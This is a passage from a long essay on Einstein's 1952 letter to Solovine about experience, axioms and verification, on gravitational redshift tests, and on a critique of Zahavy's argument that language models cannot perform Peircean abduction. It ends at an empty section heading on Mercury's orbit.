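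Einstein wrote his *Autobiographical Notes* in 1946, and they appeared in print in 1949. He wrote that concepts and statements get their content only through their connection with sense experiences, which is itself intuitive. In his view, scientific truth differs from empty fantasy only in how securely people can make this connection. He judged theories by two standards: they must not contradict the facts, and their premises should be simple and natural. In a passage of the *Notes* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Einstein complained that Mach had failed to see how constructive and speculative all thinking is, and had therefore condemned the theory of atoms.

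Historians disagree about how much Einstein's philosophy changed over these years. Holton argues that in the mid-1910s Einstein gave up a sympathy for Mach's kind of philosophy and came to believe firmly in a physical reality behind the observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article rejects this and argues that Einstein's main ideas stayed much the same throughout. Whoever is right, Einstein consistently held from 1918 onwards that logic does not lead from experience to the principles.

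### What the letter contains

On 7 May 1952 Einstein wrote to his friend Solovine to answer two criticisms. He first defended himself against the charge that he was uncritical about plans for a world government, then turned to the theory of knowledge. The published volume includes Einstein's letters but not Solovine's, so it does not show exactly what Solovine had misunderstood.

The misunderstanding may come from confusing the May letter with Einstein's previous one, of 30 March 1952, which has since appeared separately as *On the Rational Order of the World*. Solovine had found it strange that Einstein called the comprehensibility of the world a miracle. Einstein replied that one ought to expect a chaotic world, with only the kind of order that people create by putting words in alphabetical order. He saw a different kind of order in Newton's theory of gravity. People proposed its axioms,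 but it could succeed only because the world itself is highly ordered. The March letter is therefore about why human axioms work at all, while the May letter is about how people arrive at them and test what follows.

His explanation consists of a drawing and four numbered points. In the drawing, a horizontal line at the bottom stands for the experiences (E), and a curved arrow rises from it to the axioms (A). Straight lines run down from the axioms to a row of deduced statements (S, S′ and S″), and broken lines lead from these back to the experiences. Zahavy calls the step represented by the curved arrow the jump, but the text of the letter contains neither that word nor a "J".

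Einstein's first point is that immediate experiences are our data. He means something more basic than the data in a laboratory notebook. Someone who reads 20 degrees off a thermometer sees a coloured thread that ends beside a mark, and the temperature is an interpretation of what they see. Strictly speaking, even "all bodies fall alike" is not an immediate experience, because it contains the concepts of a body and falling and covers cases that nobody has watched.

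Einstein's second point is that the axioms depend psychologically on the experiences, but that there is "no logical route leading from the E's to the A's", only an intuitive connection. For example, a person who had never felt weight or seen anything fall would be unlikely to think of the equivalence principle. But these experiences do not entail the principle, and before 1907 everyone had them without arriving at it.

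Einstein says in the letter that the intuitive connection involves no logic, but he does not explain how it works. Even if he had, his account would need checking. In a 1933 lecture, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he advised anyone curious about a theoretical physicist's methods: "Don't listen to his words, examine his achievements." His reason was that a theorist's constructions seem so natural to him that he takes them for given realities. Comparing the Zurich Notebook with Einstein's later recollections supports this caution.

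In the third point, Einstein says that particular statements follow from the axioms by logic and "can lay claim to exactness". That exactness applies to the deduction, not to the axioms.

Einstein's fourth point is that the axioms are tested by comparing the deduced statements with experience, and that this step also lies outside logic. A statement consists of concepts and an experience does not, so no rule of inference leads from one to the other.

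His example is the concept "dog". Someone walking in a park sees a brown shape move, hears barking and says that there is a dog. Nobody has a definition of "dog" in terms of colours and sounds that would let them deduce this. A chihuahua and a Great Dane look less alike than some dogs and wolves do, and a child learns the word from a handful of cases. The connection between the concept and what people see and hear is intuitive, but it is very reliable, since people who look at the same animal almost never disagree about whether it is a dog.

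Einstein gives theology as the opposite case. A theologian can reason correctly from axioms to many conclusions, but in Einstein's view nobody can connect those conclusions at all securely with sense experience, so the reasoning is of no use for understanding reality. Believers who appeal to religious experience would dispute the example, but it still illustrates that correct deductions are not enough to make a system knowledge of the world. The system also needs a connection with sense experience, which logic does not supply.

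Einstein ends the letter by saying that it all comes down to the "eternally problematical connection" between the world of ideas and what people can experience. A year later he applied the same thought to one of his own books, which Solovine was translating. Solovine had proposed corrections to the passages that based geometry on fixed bodies. On 28 May 1953 Einstein admitted that perfectly fixed bodies do not exist and that one can never derive concepts logically from experience in a way that is beyond criticism. But to teach and to make discoveries, he wrote, people have to proceed as if they could: "Unless one sins against logic, one generally gets nowhere". He compared this to using a scaffold, which is needed to build a house but is not part of it.

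### Three doubtful places in the English text

Einstein wrote to Solovine in German. Wade Baskin's English translation seems to have errors in three places in the scheme.

In the printed text, the fourth point begins by connecting "the A's" to the experiences through verification, but the "A" is almost certainly a slip for "S". The explanation that follows is about the concepts that appear in S, and in the scheme scientists compare the deduced statements, S, with experience.

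The second point is also obscure where the English text describes the intuitive connection between experiences and axioms as always "re-turning". The word could mean that scientists keep going back from their axioms to experience. It could also be a mistranslation of a German phrase such as *auf Widerruf*, "until revoked", by someone who took *wider* ("against") for *wieder* ("again"). Einstein would then have meant that the connection is always provisional, which fits the 1919 article, in which no principle is ever safe from replacement. On either reading, he denies that there is a logical route from experiences to axioms, so the main claim of the second point does not depend on the word.

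The remaining problem is more serious, because the printed sentence reverses Einstein's argument. According to the English text, the relation between deduced statements and experiences is in practice "much less certain than the relation between the A's and the E's". But his example of the dog, immediately afterwards, is of a very secure relation. He then adds that logic would be useless for understanding reality if people could not establish such a relation with a high degree of certainty. If the printed ranking were right, physicists would be surer of their axioms than of the observations they use to test them, and there would be little point in testing.

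A syllable may have been lost, and Einstein may have written that the relation is much less *uncertain*. If so, the ranking, the dog and the theology would all be consistent, because people can tell whether they are looking at a dog far more reliably than they can choose the axioms of physics. The *Autobiographical Notes* support this reading, since Einstein there distinguishes truth from fantasy by how securely people can connect statements with experience.

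The English text alone is not enough to determine the German wording at the last two places. Hentschel (1992), in *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, calls the letter the most systematic summary of Einstein's views on knowledge. Hentschel also notes that the 1956 French edition reproduces the letter in facsimile on page 120, so readers with that edition can check both places.

### One prediction, from falling bodies to a tower at Harvard

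The effect of gravity on the frequency of light illustrates all four points. Einstein started from the experience that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate, and from there he arrived at the equivalence principle. The effect can be deduced from that principle in a few lines, but physicists took more than fifty years to measure it reliably.

For the deduction, take Einstein's accelerated box again, with height h and an upward acceleration g. A lamp on the floor sends light to a detector on the ceiling. At the speed of light, c, the journey takes a time of about h/c, and in that time the ceiling gains the speed

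v = g × (h/c) = gh/c.

When the light arrives, the detector is therefore moving upwards faster, by v, than the lamp was when the light left it. For the light this is the same as if the detector were moving away from the lamp. An observer who moves away from a source of waves receives the crests at longer intervals, which is why the note of a siren sounds lower to someone driving away from it. This is the Doppler effect. As long as v is far below the speed of light, the frequency f drops by the fraction v/c:

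Δf/f = v/c = gh/c².

By the equivalence principle, the same shift must occur in a box that stands still on the Earth, where g is the strength of gravity. The deduced statement is that light climbing a height h arrives with its frequency lowered by the fraction gh/c². Physicists call this the gravitational redshift because lower frequencies lie towards the red end of the visible spectrum.

Light takes 75 billionths of a second to climb 22.5 metres. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the ceiling gains about 0.00000074 metres per second in that time, or less than three millimetres an hour. Dividing by the speed of light gives a fractional shift of 2.46 × 10⁻¹⁵. A clock at the foot of a tower of that height would fall one second behind a clock at the top in about thirteen million years.

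Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the effect over this height in 1960, in a tower of the physics laboratory at Harvard. They used gamma rays, which are light of very high frequency, from iron-57 nuclei. In a solid, these nuclei emit within an extremely narrow range of frequencies, and other iron-57 nuclei absorb strongly only within the same range. A small change in frequency on the way therefore changes how many rays pass through the iron-57 absorber at the far end. Pound and Rebka moved the source back and forth at known speeds, which added known Doppler shifts, and calculated the gravitational shift from the changes in the count.

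They sent the rays up the tower in some runs and down it in others. Falling light gains as much frequency as rising light loses, so the difference between the two directions should be twice gh/c², or 4.92 × 10⁻¹⁵. They measured 5.13 × 10⁻¹⁵, with an uncertainty of about ten per cent. Five years later Pound and Joseph Snider confirmed the prediction to about one per cent.

Einstein's fourth point applies to this measurement too. Pound and Rebka recorded counts, and the raw shifts they calculated from them were several times larger than the gravitational shift they were looking for. Source and absorber were not perfectly matched, which produced a shift of its own, and they removed it by taking the difference between the upward and downward runs. A temperature difference of about one degree between source and absorber would have produced another shift, as large as the effect of gravity, so they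 monitored the temperatures and corrected for it. Physicists have good reasons to accept these corrections, but those reasons come from other parts of physics and from experience with instruments, not from the equivalence principle.

### When statement and experience do not match

Before 1960 the comparison had gone badly. Light leaving the Sun should arrive with its frequency lowered by about two parts in a million, a far larger effect than the one in the tower. But the Sun is hot and turbulent, and other causes shift its light as well. Hentschel describes how Einstein searched older publications for signs of the redshift. In 1911 Einstein pointed out that Charles Fabry and Henri Buisson, among others, had already measured shifts of about the right size. They had attributed the shifts to pressure in the absorbing layer of gas, so they and Einstein connected the same measurements with different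 statements.

Later observers disagreed, and by 1920 the evidence was poor enough for some physicists to consider how general relativity might survive without a redshift. Einstein held that the theory would have to be given up if there were no redshift, because the redshift follows directly from the equivalence principle. Hentschel traces this attitude to Duhem's picture of theories as tightly connected wholes. Duhem had stressed that a physicist can always rescue a theory by adjusting it somewhere, but Einstein thought such adjustments would ruin its consistency, and he preferred to keep it whole or abandon it.

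Einstein didn't give up a theory at the first contrary result, though. In 1907 he admitted that Walter Kaufmann's measurements on fast electrons agreed considerably better with two rival theories than with special relativity. He still thought the rivals improbable, because their assumptions about the electron did not follow from any theory that covered a wider range of phenomena. If he had dropped his axioms whenever S and E disagreed, he would have abandoned special relativity within two years of publishing it. More sensitive experiments on electrons later supported him. When Dayton Miller reported in 1925 that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists had once thought carried light, Einstein suspected that temperature differences had misled Miller.

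The redshift is also a real example of different axioms leading to the same consequence. In August 1913 Einstein wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich about a rival theory of gravity by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. He called it very reasonable and said it was consistent without the equivalence principle. Nordström's theory also predicted a redshift, so measuring one would not have decided between the two theories. Einstein's theory predicted that gravity bends light, however, and Nordström's ruled this out. Einstein told Freundlich that nothing more could be done by theoretical means and that observations at the next solar eclipse would have to settle the question.

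War prevented the measurement in 1914, and British expeditions made it in May 1919. On 27 September Einstein learned by telegram that their provisional value for the deflection of light grazing the Sun was between 0.9 and 1.8 seconds of arc. He had predicted 1.75. He wrote to his mother the same day with the "joyous news". Hentschel uses this letter to cast doubt on a famous story told by Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, then a student in Berlin. In her story, Einstein is unmoved by the result and says he would have pitied God if it had turned out otherwise, since the theory was correct all the same.

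By 1952 he did talk that way. On 12 May, five days after the letter to Solovine, he told the physicist Max Born that even if light did not bend, Mercury's orbit did not turn and no redshift existed, "the gravitational equations would still be convincing because they avoid the inertial system". An inertial system is a frame of reference that is not accelerating. Newton's mechanics and special relativity both give such frames a privileged position without explaining why, and Einstein thought it a great merit of general relativity that it gives them no such position. Hentschel considers the remark typical of Einstein's disregard for experiments from about 1928 onwards.

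Einstein's remark to Born is hard to reconcile with what he had told Solovine that week. He was appealing to one of the two standards in the *Autobiographical Notes*, simple and natural premises, and dismissing the other, agreement with the facts. But equations that fail every comparison with experience would be no better than theology in his own example. He was partly reacting to Born's letter about Freundlich's eclipse measurements of 1929, which deviated slightly from the prediction. Einstein complained in reply that people always overestimate the accuracy of measurement.

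But Einstein was also working on a theory for which no such comparison was possible. He had been trying for decades to extend general relativity into a unified field theory that would also cover electromagnetism. In the letter of May 1953, he told Solovine that the latest version might be perfect as a deductive theory, because it needed so few independent concepts and hypotheses. But nobody could tell whether experience confirmed it. The equations were so complicated that no known method yielded firm conclusions about their solutions, so he could not derive testable statements from his axioms. He wrote that it was even possible no one would ever know whether the theory was confirmed.

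## January 2026: how Zahavy's paper turns the scheme into stages

Einstein told Solovine that intuition, not logic, leads from experience to the axioms. He didn't explain what this intuition consists of, which leaves open whether a machine could have it. Zahavy fills this gap with a classification of reasoning that Peirce first developed in the nineteenth century. He matches the steps of the scheme to kinds of reasoning, then asks how well language models perform them.

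### From a comment on Penrose to a conference poster

Zahavy began studying the question seriously around 2020. He had learned special relativity at school, and two books by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*, made him curious about how people arrive at such theories. Penrose's claim that logic, not new measurements, drove the discovery of relativity struck him most. In 2024, while working on AlphaProof, Zahavy kept a running document on computational creativity. A comment there about Penrose caught the attention of Oliver Nash, an AlphaProof colleague, who supplied a detailed timeline and the historical background. Zahavy used Google's model Gemini to rephrase parts of the finished text.

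Zahavy agrees with Penrose only in part. Penrose argues in two books that human understanding of mathematics involves something no computer can reproduce. Zahavy limits his claim to language models and hopes that another kind of machine will turn the jump into a "reproducible algorithmic process".

Zahavy is the only author of every known version. He deposited the preprint, dated 27 January, in PhilSci-Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of science, on 28 January. In its ICML programme, Google (2026) lists only him for the poster, which he was due to present in Seoul on 9 July. The abstract on the conference site, where the paper is titled *Position: LLMs can't jump*, is the same as in January. In August, Zahavy's website still offered the January text.

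Even so, a revised version probably exists, because The Decoder attributes points to the paper that are not in the January preprint, including the story of Archimedes in his bath and a distinction between two levels of abduction. Ordinary abduction means picking the most likely explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor does with a patient's symptoms. Manipulative abduction, a term the preprint already takes from Magnani, means inventing a cause for which language has no template yet. According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that language models can do the ordinary kind.

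That is a large concession, because the abstract says that generative AI has no mechanism for abduction, and it still said so in July. If the models can do ordinary abduction, the paper has to show that the jump is the other kind.

### Peirce's beans and his later formula

Peirce explained the three kinds of inference in an article of 1878, *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, with a bag of beans and three statements:

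- Rule: all the beans from this bag are white.
- Case: these beans are from this bag.
- Result: these beans are white.

Any two of the statements can be evidence for the third. A cook who knows the rule and takes a handful from the bag can deduce, without looking, that the handful is white. A cook who knows nothing about the bag and takes out a handful of white beans may conclude by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. A cook who finds white beans on the table, next to a bag known to hold only white ones, may suppose that they came from that bag. Peirce called this inference hypothesis, and later abduction. It can be wrong, because the beans may have come from another bag.

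Another of his examples is closer to real science. Geologists find the remains of fish far inland and suppose that the sea once covered the land. They already know the rule that seas leave such remains behind. They infer a fact about one place, without changing any law of nature.

Peirce's later formula, from lectures he gave at Harvard in 1903, drops the rule and the case. With F for the fact and H for the hypothesis, it runs:

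1. Someone observes a surprising fact, F.
2. If H were true, F would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that H is true.

By then Peirce also described the three kinds of inference as successive phases of inquiry. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what else would have to be true, and induction tests those predictions. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) starts from Peirce's view that only abduction brings in new ideas. Around 1910 Peirce admitted that in almost everything he had printed before 1900 he had more or less mixed up hypothesis and induction.

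Peirce gave two accounts of abduction that are not equivalent. Zahavy uses the three-part scheme of 1878, but his only reference is to Peirce's *Collected Papers* with the year 1934, when the volume containing the Harvard lectures was published. The 1878 scheme, with its example of the beans, is in a volume published in 1932.

### Rule, case and result as a computer program

Zahavy translates Peirce's terms into programming. The rule becomes the definition of a function, the case becomes its input, and the result becomes its output. Deduction means running the function. If it squares a number, for example, an input of 3 gives 9. Induction means finding a function that fits known pairs of inputs and outputs. A programmer who sees that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9 may guess that the function squares its input. Abduction, in the form Peirce gave it in 1878, means inferring the input from the function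 and the output. If the function squares its input and returns 9, the input was probably 3, though it could have been −3.

Zahavy then connects these kinds of reasoning with the letter:

| Step in the scheme | Einstein's letter | Zahavy's kind of reasoning | Zahavy's verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences to axioms (E to A) | Intuitive, with no logical route | Abduction (the jump) | Structurally incapable |
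| Axioms to statements (A to S) | Logical | Deduction | Improving fast; could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions |
| Statements back to experiences (S to E) | Also outside logic, though very reliable in practice | None | None |

Induction has no row because Zahavy doesn't give it a step of its own. He treats it as a rival candidate for the step from E to A, and argues that language models have mastered it but that it could not have produced Einstein's axioms. *The Socratic PAUSE* makes the arrangement clearer by adding an arrow for induction, from experiences to regularities. That all bodies fall alike is such a regularity, and the equivalence principle is an axiom that would explain it.

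Zahavy uses two systems as examples of what is missing. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana, automates the steps of a machine-learning study, but he says it only recombines concepts that people already have. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by changing them and keeping the versions that score best. Zahavy objects that it needs such a score to work towards, which Einstein did not have.

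### The argument by elimination

The paper's argument comes down to five statements:

1. Induction needs data that the existing theory fails to fit, and in 1907 there were hardly any, so induction did not supply the axioms of general relativity.
2. Axioms are premises, so deduction did not supply them either.
3. Einstein arrived at them all the same, so he used a further process, which is abduction.
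4. Language models have induction and, increasingly, deduction, but no mechanism for abduction.
5. A language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could therefore not have invented general relativity.

The first three statements form an argument by elimination, ruling out deduction and induction to leave a third process. The argument holds only if the list of processes is complete and they did not work in combination. But Einstein's notebooks show him deducing consequences from a candidate set of equations, comparing them with what he knew and changing the candidate. Although neither deduction nor induction could have done that alone, it does not follow that a single further process did.

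The step that remains after the elimination could also be several processes under one name. Gangloff argues this for mathematics in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. Alan Turing found his abstract computing machine by looking at how a human clerk follows a rulebook. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from the physics of heat and used it to classify abstract mathematical systems. Each route introduced a concept that nobody could have deduced from the existing ones, but a system good at borrowing from physics might never examine how clerks work. Gangloff leaves open whether either route counts as abduction in Peirce's sense.

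An axiom cannot be deduced within its own theory, but the same statement may be deducible from other assumptions. Euclid assumed a postulate about when two straight lines meet. Many modern textbooks assume instead that exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point outside it, and prove Euclid's postulate from that.

Zahavy's own list of Einstein's seven principles includes an example, the principle that the energy of a gravitational field is itself a source of gravity. Zahavy writes that Einstein "deduced" this from the equivalence of mass and energy and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. According to Balani and Panda's *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Yong Zheng-Xin goes further in a reply to Zahavy, arguing that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's field equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory.

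Zahavy has a good answer: every chain of deductions starts from premises. Feynman needed them too, including quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1907. So some premises must come from a source other than deduction. The examples only show that fewer premises may need such a source than the paper suggests.

Zahavy also counts as deduction some work that looks more like guessing. He says that proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism is "fundamentally a deduction". But by his own definition a deduction guarantees its conclusion, and an analogy doesn't. Copying the laws of electricity exactly would make two masses repel each other, as two positive charges do, so the physicist has to decide which features of Maxwell's theory to keep. If a language model can make that sort of decision, it can already do part of what Zahavy reserves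 for the jump, and if it can't, less of Einstein's work was deduction than Zahavy says.

The fourth statement, that language models have no mechanism for abduction, needs a different kind of support, because the history of physics cannot show what a neural network is unable to do. Zahavy argues that the models lack this mechanism because they have no physical experience. Balani and Panda also report an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues that language models only appear to reason abductively. The texts they learn from are full of finished explanations, so a model can produce a plausible hypothesis without having noticed anything surprising or looked for its cause. This is a good reason not to count every clever answer as a jump. But human physicists also learn from finished explanations, and nobody concludes that they only appear to reason abductively.

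### The same argument applied to Planck

Balani and Panda use the elimination argument on a different discovery. A hot body gives off radiation at many frequencies. Classical physics implied that the energy should grow without limit towards high frequencies, so that a warm oven would contain an infinite amount of it. In 1900 Max Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

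E = hν,

where E here stands for energy, ν is the frequency and h a new constant of nature. At high frequencies a single unit is so large that it hardly ever occurs, and the total stays finite.

Classical physics treated energy as continuous, so nobody could have deduced Planck's assumption from it. This supports Zahavy, and the result is clearly a new rule. But Planck didn't imagine a fall or draw on any other bodily experience, so Balani and Panda keep the elimination but reject Zahavy's account of what machines are missing.

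Their case against induction is weaker. They write that there was no dataset to compress, and that the absurdity of an infinite energy forced Planck to act. But in October 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had measured radiation at long wavelengths and found that it did not fit the formula Planck had been defending. That error signal led Planck to a new formula that fitted, before he had any theory for it. About eight weeks later he presented a derivation, which required the units of energy. The axiom came when he looked for premises from which the formula would follow. Peirce's formula of 1903 describes abduction in this way, and Planck was explaining a result he had already found by fitting the data.

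### "Or a new Rule"

The paper's conclusion depends on a short addition to Peirce's definition of abduction. Zahavy defines abduction as the inference from a rule and a result to a case, and adds in brackets "or a new Rule". An axiom is a rule, so without those words the definition would not cover inferring an axiom.

The addition does not fit the scheme of 1878, which has three statements and so three ways to choose the conclusion. Deduction ends in a result, induction in a rule and abduction in a case. An inference from one rule to another is different because its conclusion overturns one of its premises. Suppose the program that supposedly squares real numbers returns −4. No input explains this, so the programmer concludes that the program does something else. People do reason this way, and scientific revolutions may depend on it, but it is not a rearrangement of rule, case and result.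 Balani and Panda attribute the wider definition to Peirce himself, and Gangloff repeats it in his summary of Peirce.

One of Zahavy's examples blurs the boundary between induction and abduction. In ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI, the solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids, works out the hidden rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Inferring a rule from cases and results fits Zahavy's definition of induction, but he calls it abduction here because there are too few examples for statistics. That distinguishes the two kinds of inference by the amount of data rather than by their form. Yet his illustration of induction, a function that satisfies a set of tests, may rest on just as few examples.

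One of two ways to defend the addition is to use the formula of 1903, which puts no limit on what the hypothesis may be. Peirce himself thought that such reasoning could produce a law. He called Johannes Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars the greatest piece of such reasoning ever performed, and criticised Mill for seeing it as only a description of the facts. This defence works, but it creates a difficulty for Zahavy. Kepler had many years of Tycho Brahe's observations, and his early models visibly failed to fit them. If that was abduction, then abduction does not require a shortage of data, and a system that learns from errors might be capable of some of it.

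The other defence keeps the scheme of 1878 and treats Einstein's idea as a case:

- Rule: in an accelerated box, bodies of every material fall to the floor alike.
- Result: near the Earth, bodies of every material fall alike.
- Case: a laboratory at rest on the Earth is, for physical purposes, an accelerated box.

This is close to what Farmer calls identity abduction, which means inferring that two things people had treated as different are the same, and stating what corresponds to what. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example, and of all these readings, this one fits the events of 1907 best. But it doesn't fully account for Einstein's step, because observations of falling balls support the comparison only for falling balls, while Einstein asserted it for light, clocks and everything else. That extension turned an observation about boxes into an axiom with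 new consequences.

On this reading the jump also looks less exceptional, because physicists knew both the rule and the result long before 1907. Zahavy could reply that nobody had considered acceleration as an explanation for gravity, so there was no set of known candidates to choose from. This is reasonable, but it places the difficulty in thinking of the hypothesis at all, which Peirce's formula doesn't explain.

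### Frankfurt's objection

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out the gap in *Peirce's Notion of Abduction* (1958). It shows as soon as one fills in the formula with Einstein's idea:

1. All bodies fall with the same acceleration, which is surprising.
2. If gravity and acceleration were equivalent, this would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

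The hypothesis already appears in the second line, so whoever writes that line has already thought of it, and the inference cannot have produced it. The beans have the same problem, because the cook must think of the bag before concluding that the beans came out of it. Peirce said abduction is the only inference that introduces new ideas, but his formula includes the new idea as a premise, with no account of how anyone got it.

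The formula doesn't select one hypothesis either. The hypothesis that a law of nature simply makes the two masses equal would also make the equal fall of all bodies a matter of course, but it would predict nothing about light or clocks.

The usual reply is to separate creating an explanation from evaluating it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models by Moein Salimi and colleagues, describes this distinction as a recurring theme in the history of the subject and builds its own framework on it. The formula describes evaluation, meaning when a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously, and Frankfurt's objection does not apply to that. How the hypothesis is created then has to be explained separately.

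Peirce had the beginnings of an explanation of how people arrive at good hypotheses. He said that the suggestion comes "like a flash", and he thought people have an instinct for guessing right. He compared it to the instinct of a newly hatched chick, which picks up food and eats it without first going through all possible theories. Endlessly many hypotheses would explain any fact, so without some such bias nobody would ever reach a good one. Zahavy similarly describes a "physical prior", a set of expectations that helped Einstein reduce the number of axioms he had to consider. Neither proposal is by definition limited to living things. Training also leaves a neural network with strong expectations, but it is an open question whether they are of any use where existing theories fail.

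Zahavy's argument depends on which of the two tasks he means. According to The Decoder, he grants that the models can pick the most plausible explanation from known candidates, which is evaluation, so the task he denies them must be creation. The preprint divides Einstein's thought experiment into two stages. Einstein first imagines an observation, and then finds an explanation for it by abductive reasoning. If abductive reasoning only evaluates, the explanation must have come from the imagined scene or from somewhere the paper does not mention.

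Newton's framework fully explains what the physicist in the accelerated box would see when the box is described from outside, although Zahavy writes that it offered no satisfying explanation. It did not explain why bodies on Earth fall alike. The box belongs in the second line of the formula, where we can deduce from ordinary mechanics that bodies would have to fall alike if gravity were equivalent to acceleration. The falling man may well have suggested this hypothesis to Einstein, but Einstein did not explain how in his recollections.

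### The label and the letter

Einstein's letter mentions neither Peirce nor abduction. Holton, the historian who wrote about themata, labelled the leap J before Zahavy did, in a 1979 essay on how Einstein thought theories arise. He named the whole process EJASE, after its successive steps. Zahavy uses the term "E-J-A diagram" but does not cite Holton, and his references do not include the letter itself. He replaces Einstein's drawing with a reconstruction by an image generator, which garbled the symbols for the axioms, and he notes the irony in the caption. Since Zahavy's paper, Farmer and *The Socratic PAUSE* have both written as if Einstein had called the step a jump.

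Einstein only denies that the step is logical, whereas Peirce regarded abduction as a form of inference and therefore as part of logic. Calling Einstein's intuition abduction implies that it has a form one can write down, which Einstein did not claim.

Einstein and Peirce may have defined logic differently. Einstein's examples suggest that by logic he meant reasoning in which the conclusion follows necessarily. Abduction is not logical in that sense, and Peirce's flash of insight sounds much like Einstein's intuition. So "abduction" is a defensible name for the step, but the name doesn't explain the step and isn't evidence about machines. Einstein's denial of a logical route isn't evidence that a computer can't take the step either, because a neural network does not derive its outputs from axioms by rules of inference, even though it runs on a computer that follows exact instructions.

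The letter also includes the comparison of statements with experience, a link that the paper does not make a stage. Zahavy comes close to discussing this link when he quotes the *Autobiographical Notes* on how concepts get their content, but his quotation stops just before Einstein calls the connection between concepts and sense experience purely intuitive.

Zahavy uses the word "verification" for two different things. In his conclusion he calls deduction a "verification step" in the process of invention. That fits AlphaProof, where a program checks that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. In Einstein's letter, verification means comparing a statement with what people see and hear, which checking a proof cannot do. Zahavy acknowledges this in an earlier passage, where he writes that deduction lacks the external grounding to validate a theory's axioms.

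Although "LLMs can't jump" is about invention, and the famous tests of general relativity came later, Einstein was already comparing statements with experience while he chose his axioms. His equations had to reproduce Newton's successful results, and he knew that the Entwurf theory gave the wrong motion for Mercury. These comparisons helped him decide which axioms to keep, so they were part of the invention as well as the testing.

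Peirce's later account would have supplied the missing stage. In it, induction is the testing of predictions, so abduction would lead from E to A, deduction from A to S, and induction from S back to E. But Zahavy could not adopt this arrangement without changing his verdicts. He says that AI has mastered induction, by which he means finding patterns in data, and his evidence doesn't address whether it has mastered testing theories against the world. *The Socratic PAUSE* reports that laboratories in which AI designs experiments and robots carry them out are already speeding up this step, but insists that people must still judge what the results show.

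Einstein's own example of the step, the concept "dog", is more favourable to machines than anything else in the letter. Software that sorts photographs also recognises dogs reliably without a definition. It learns from labelled pictures, not from a rule that leads from patches of brown to the word. If that counts as the kind of connection Einstein meant, a machine can, at least for dogs, make one of the letter's two non-logical links.

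## The inductive stage: could data have led to general relativity?

Zahavy grants that AI systems have mastered induction, but he denies that the data of Einstein's time could have led such a system to general relativity. He argues against the compression view, which treats discovery as the search for a shorter description of the observations.

### Rewarding a system for saving bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes physicists as looking for programs that compress their observations. A computer could store the fall of every apple as a long list of positions. A program containing Newton's law of gravity can regenerate almost the whole list from a few starting values, and the program and those values together take up far less space than the list. He calls an unusually large saving of this kind a discovery.

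He proposes to build AI systems on the same principle. Such a system stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. For each improvement, it receives an internal reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It also chooses actions to collect data that it expects to compress better later. Because the reward is for progress, the system gains nothing from sitting in a dark room, where the record is already as short as it can be, or from watching random flicker on a screen, which no program can compress. It would keep earning rewards from watching a swinging pendulum until it had worked out the rule.

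Schmidhuber uses general relativity as one of his examples, saying it brought further compression because it compactly explains many deviations from Newton's predictions. But he specifies only what the system should aim for, not how it finds a better program. He also notes that no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

### The length of a theory and the length of its errors

Statisticians have made the idea precise as the principle of minimum description length. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest form: the best hypothesis H for the data D is the one with the smallest sum

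L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis.

Suppose a table lists a thousand heights and the time a stone took to fall from each, in thousandths of a second up to ten seconds. Each time is one of 10,000 possible values and takes about 13.3 bits to record, so the column of times needs about 13,300 bits. A reader who knows the formula t = √(2h/g) can calculate the times from the heights and needs only the small differences due to measurement error. If each difference takes 3 bits and the formula takes 100, the total falls to 3,100 bits.

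A formula with a thousand adjustable numbers could pass through every point exactly and leave no differences to record, but writing down those numbers would take about as much space as the original column. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls L(H) a complexity penalty because extra bits in the hypothesis are worthwhile only if they save at least as many bits in the data.

The measure depends on the choice of code, a weakness that affects Einstein's case. As Grünwald explains, the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes any length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice stops mattering with enough data, but with little data it can decide which hypothesis wins. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same freedom for neural networks, where the designer's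 prior assumptions about the network's adjustable values determine which settings have short descriptions. Einstein's equations for empty space fit on one line in a language with curved geometry built in, but a language made for Newton's mechanics would first need definitions of the metric and its curvature.

### Zahavy's objection

Zahavy argues that training would not have led such a system to replace Newton's theory. Developers train a neural network by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. They use the gradient of the loss to work out which small changes to the network's adjustable values will reduce it fastest. Zahavy says Newton's predictions were so good that the loss would have been close to zero, and no gradient would have led towards a new theory of space and time.

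Zahavy names one known exception, the orbit of Mercury. He thinks a system that compresses data might have accounted for it by adding a hidden planet, as astronomers did, before trying anything as elaborate as curved space.

### The gap in Mercury's orbit

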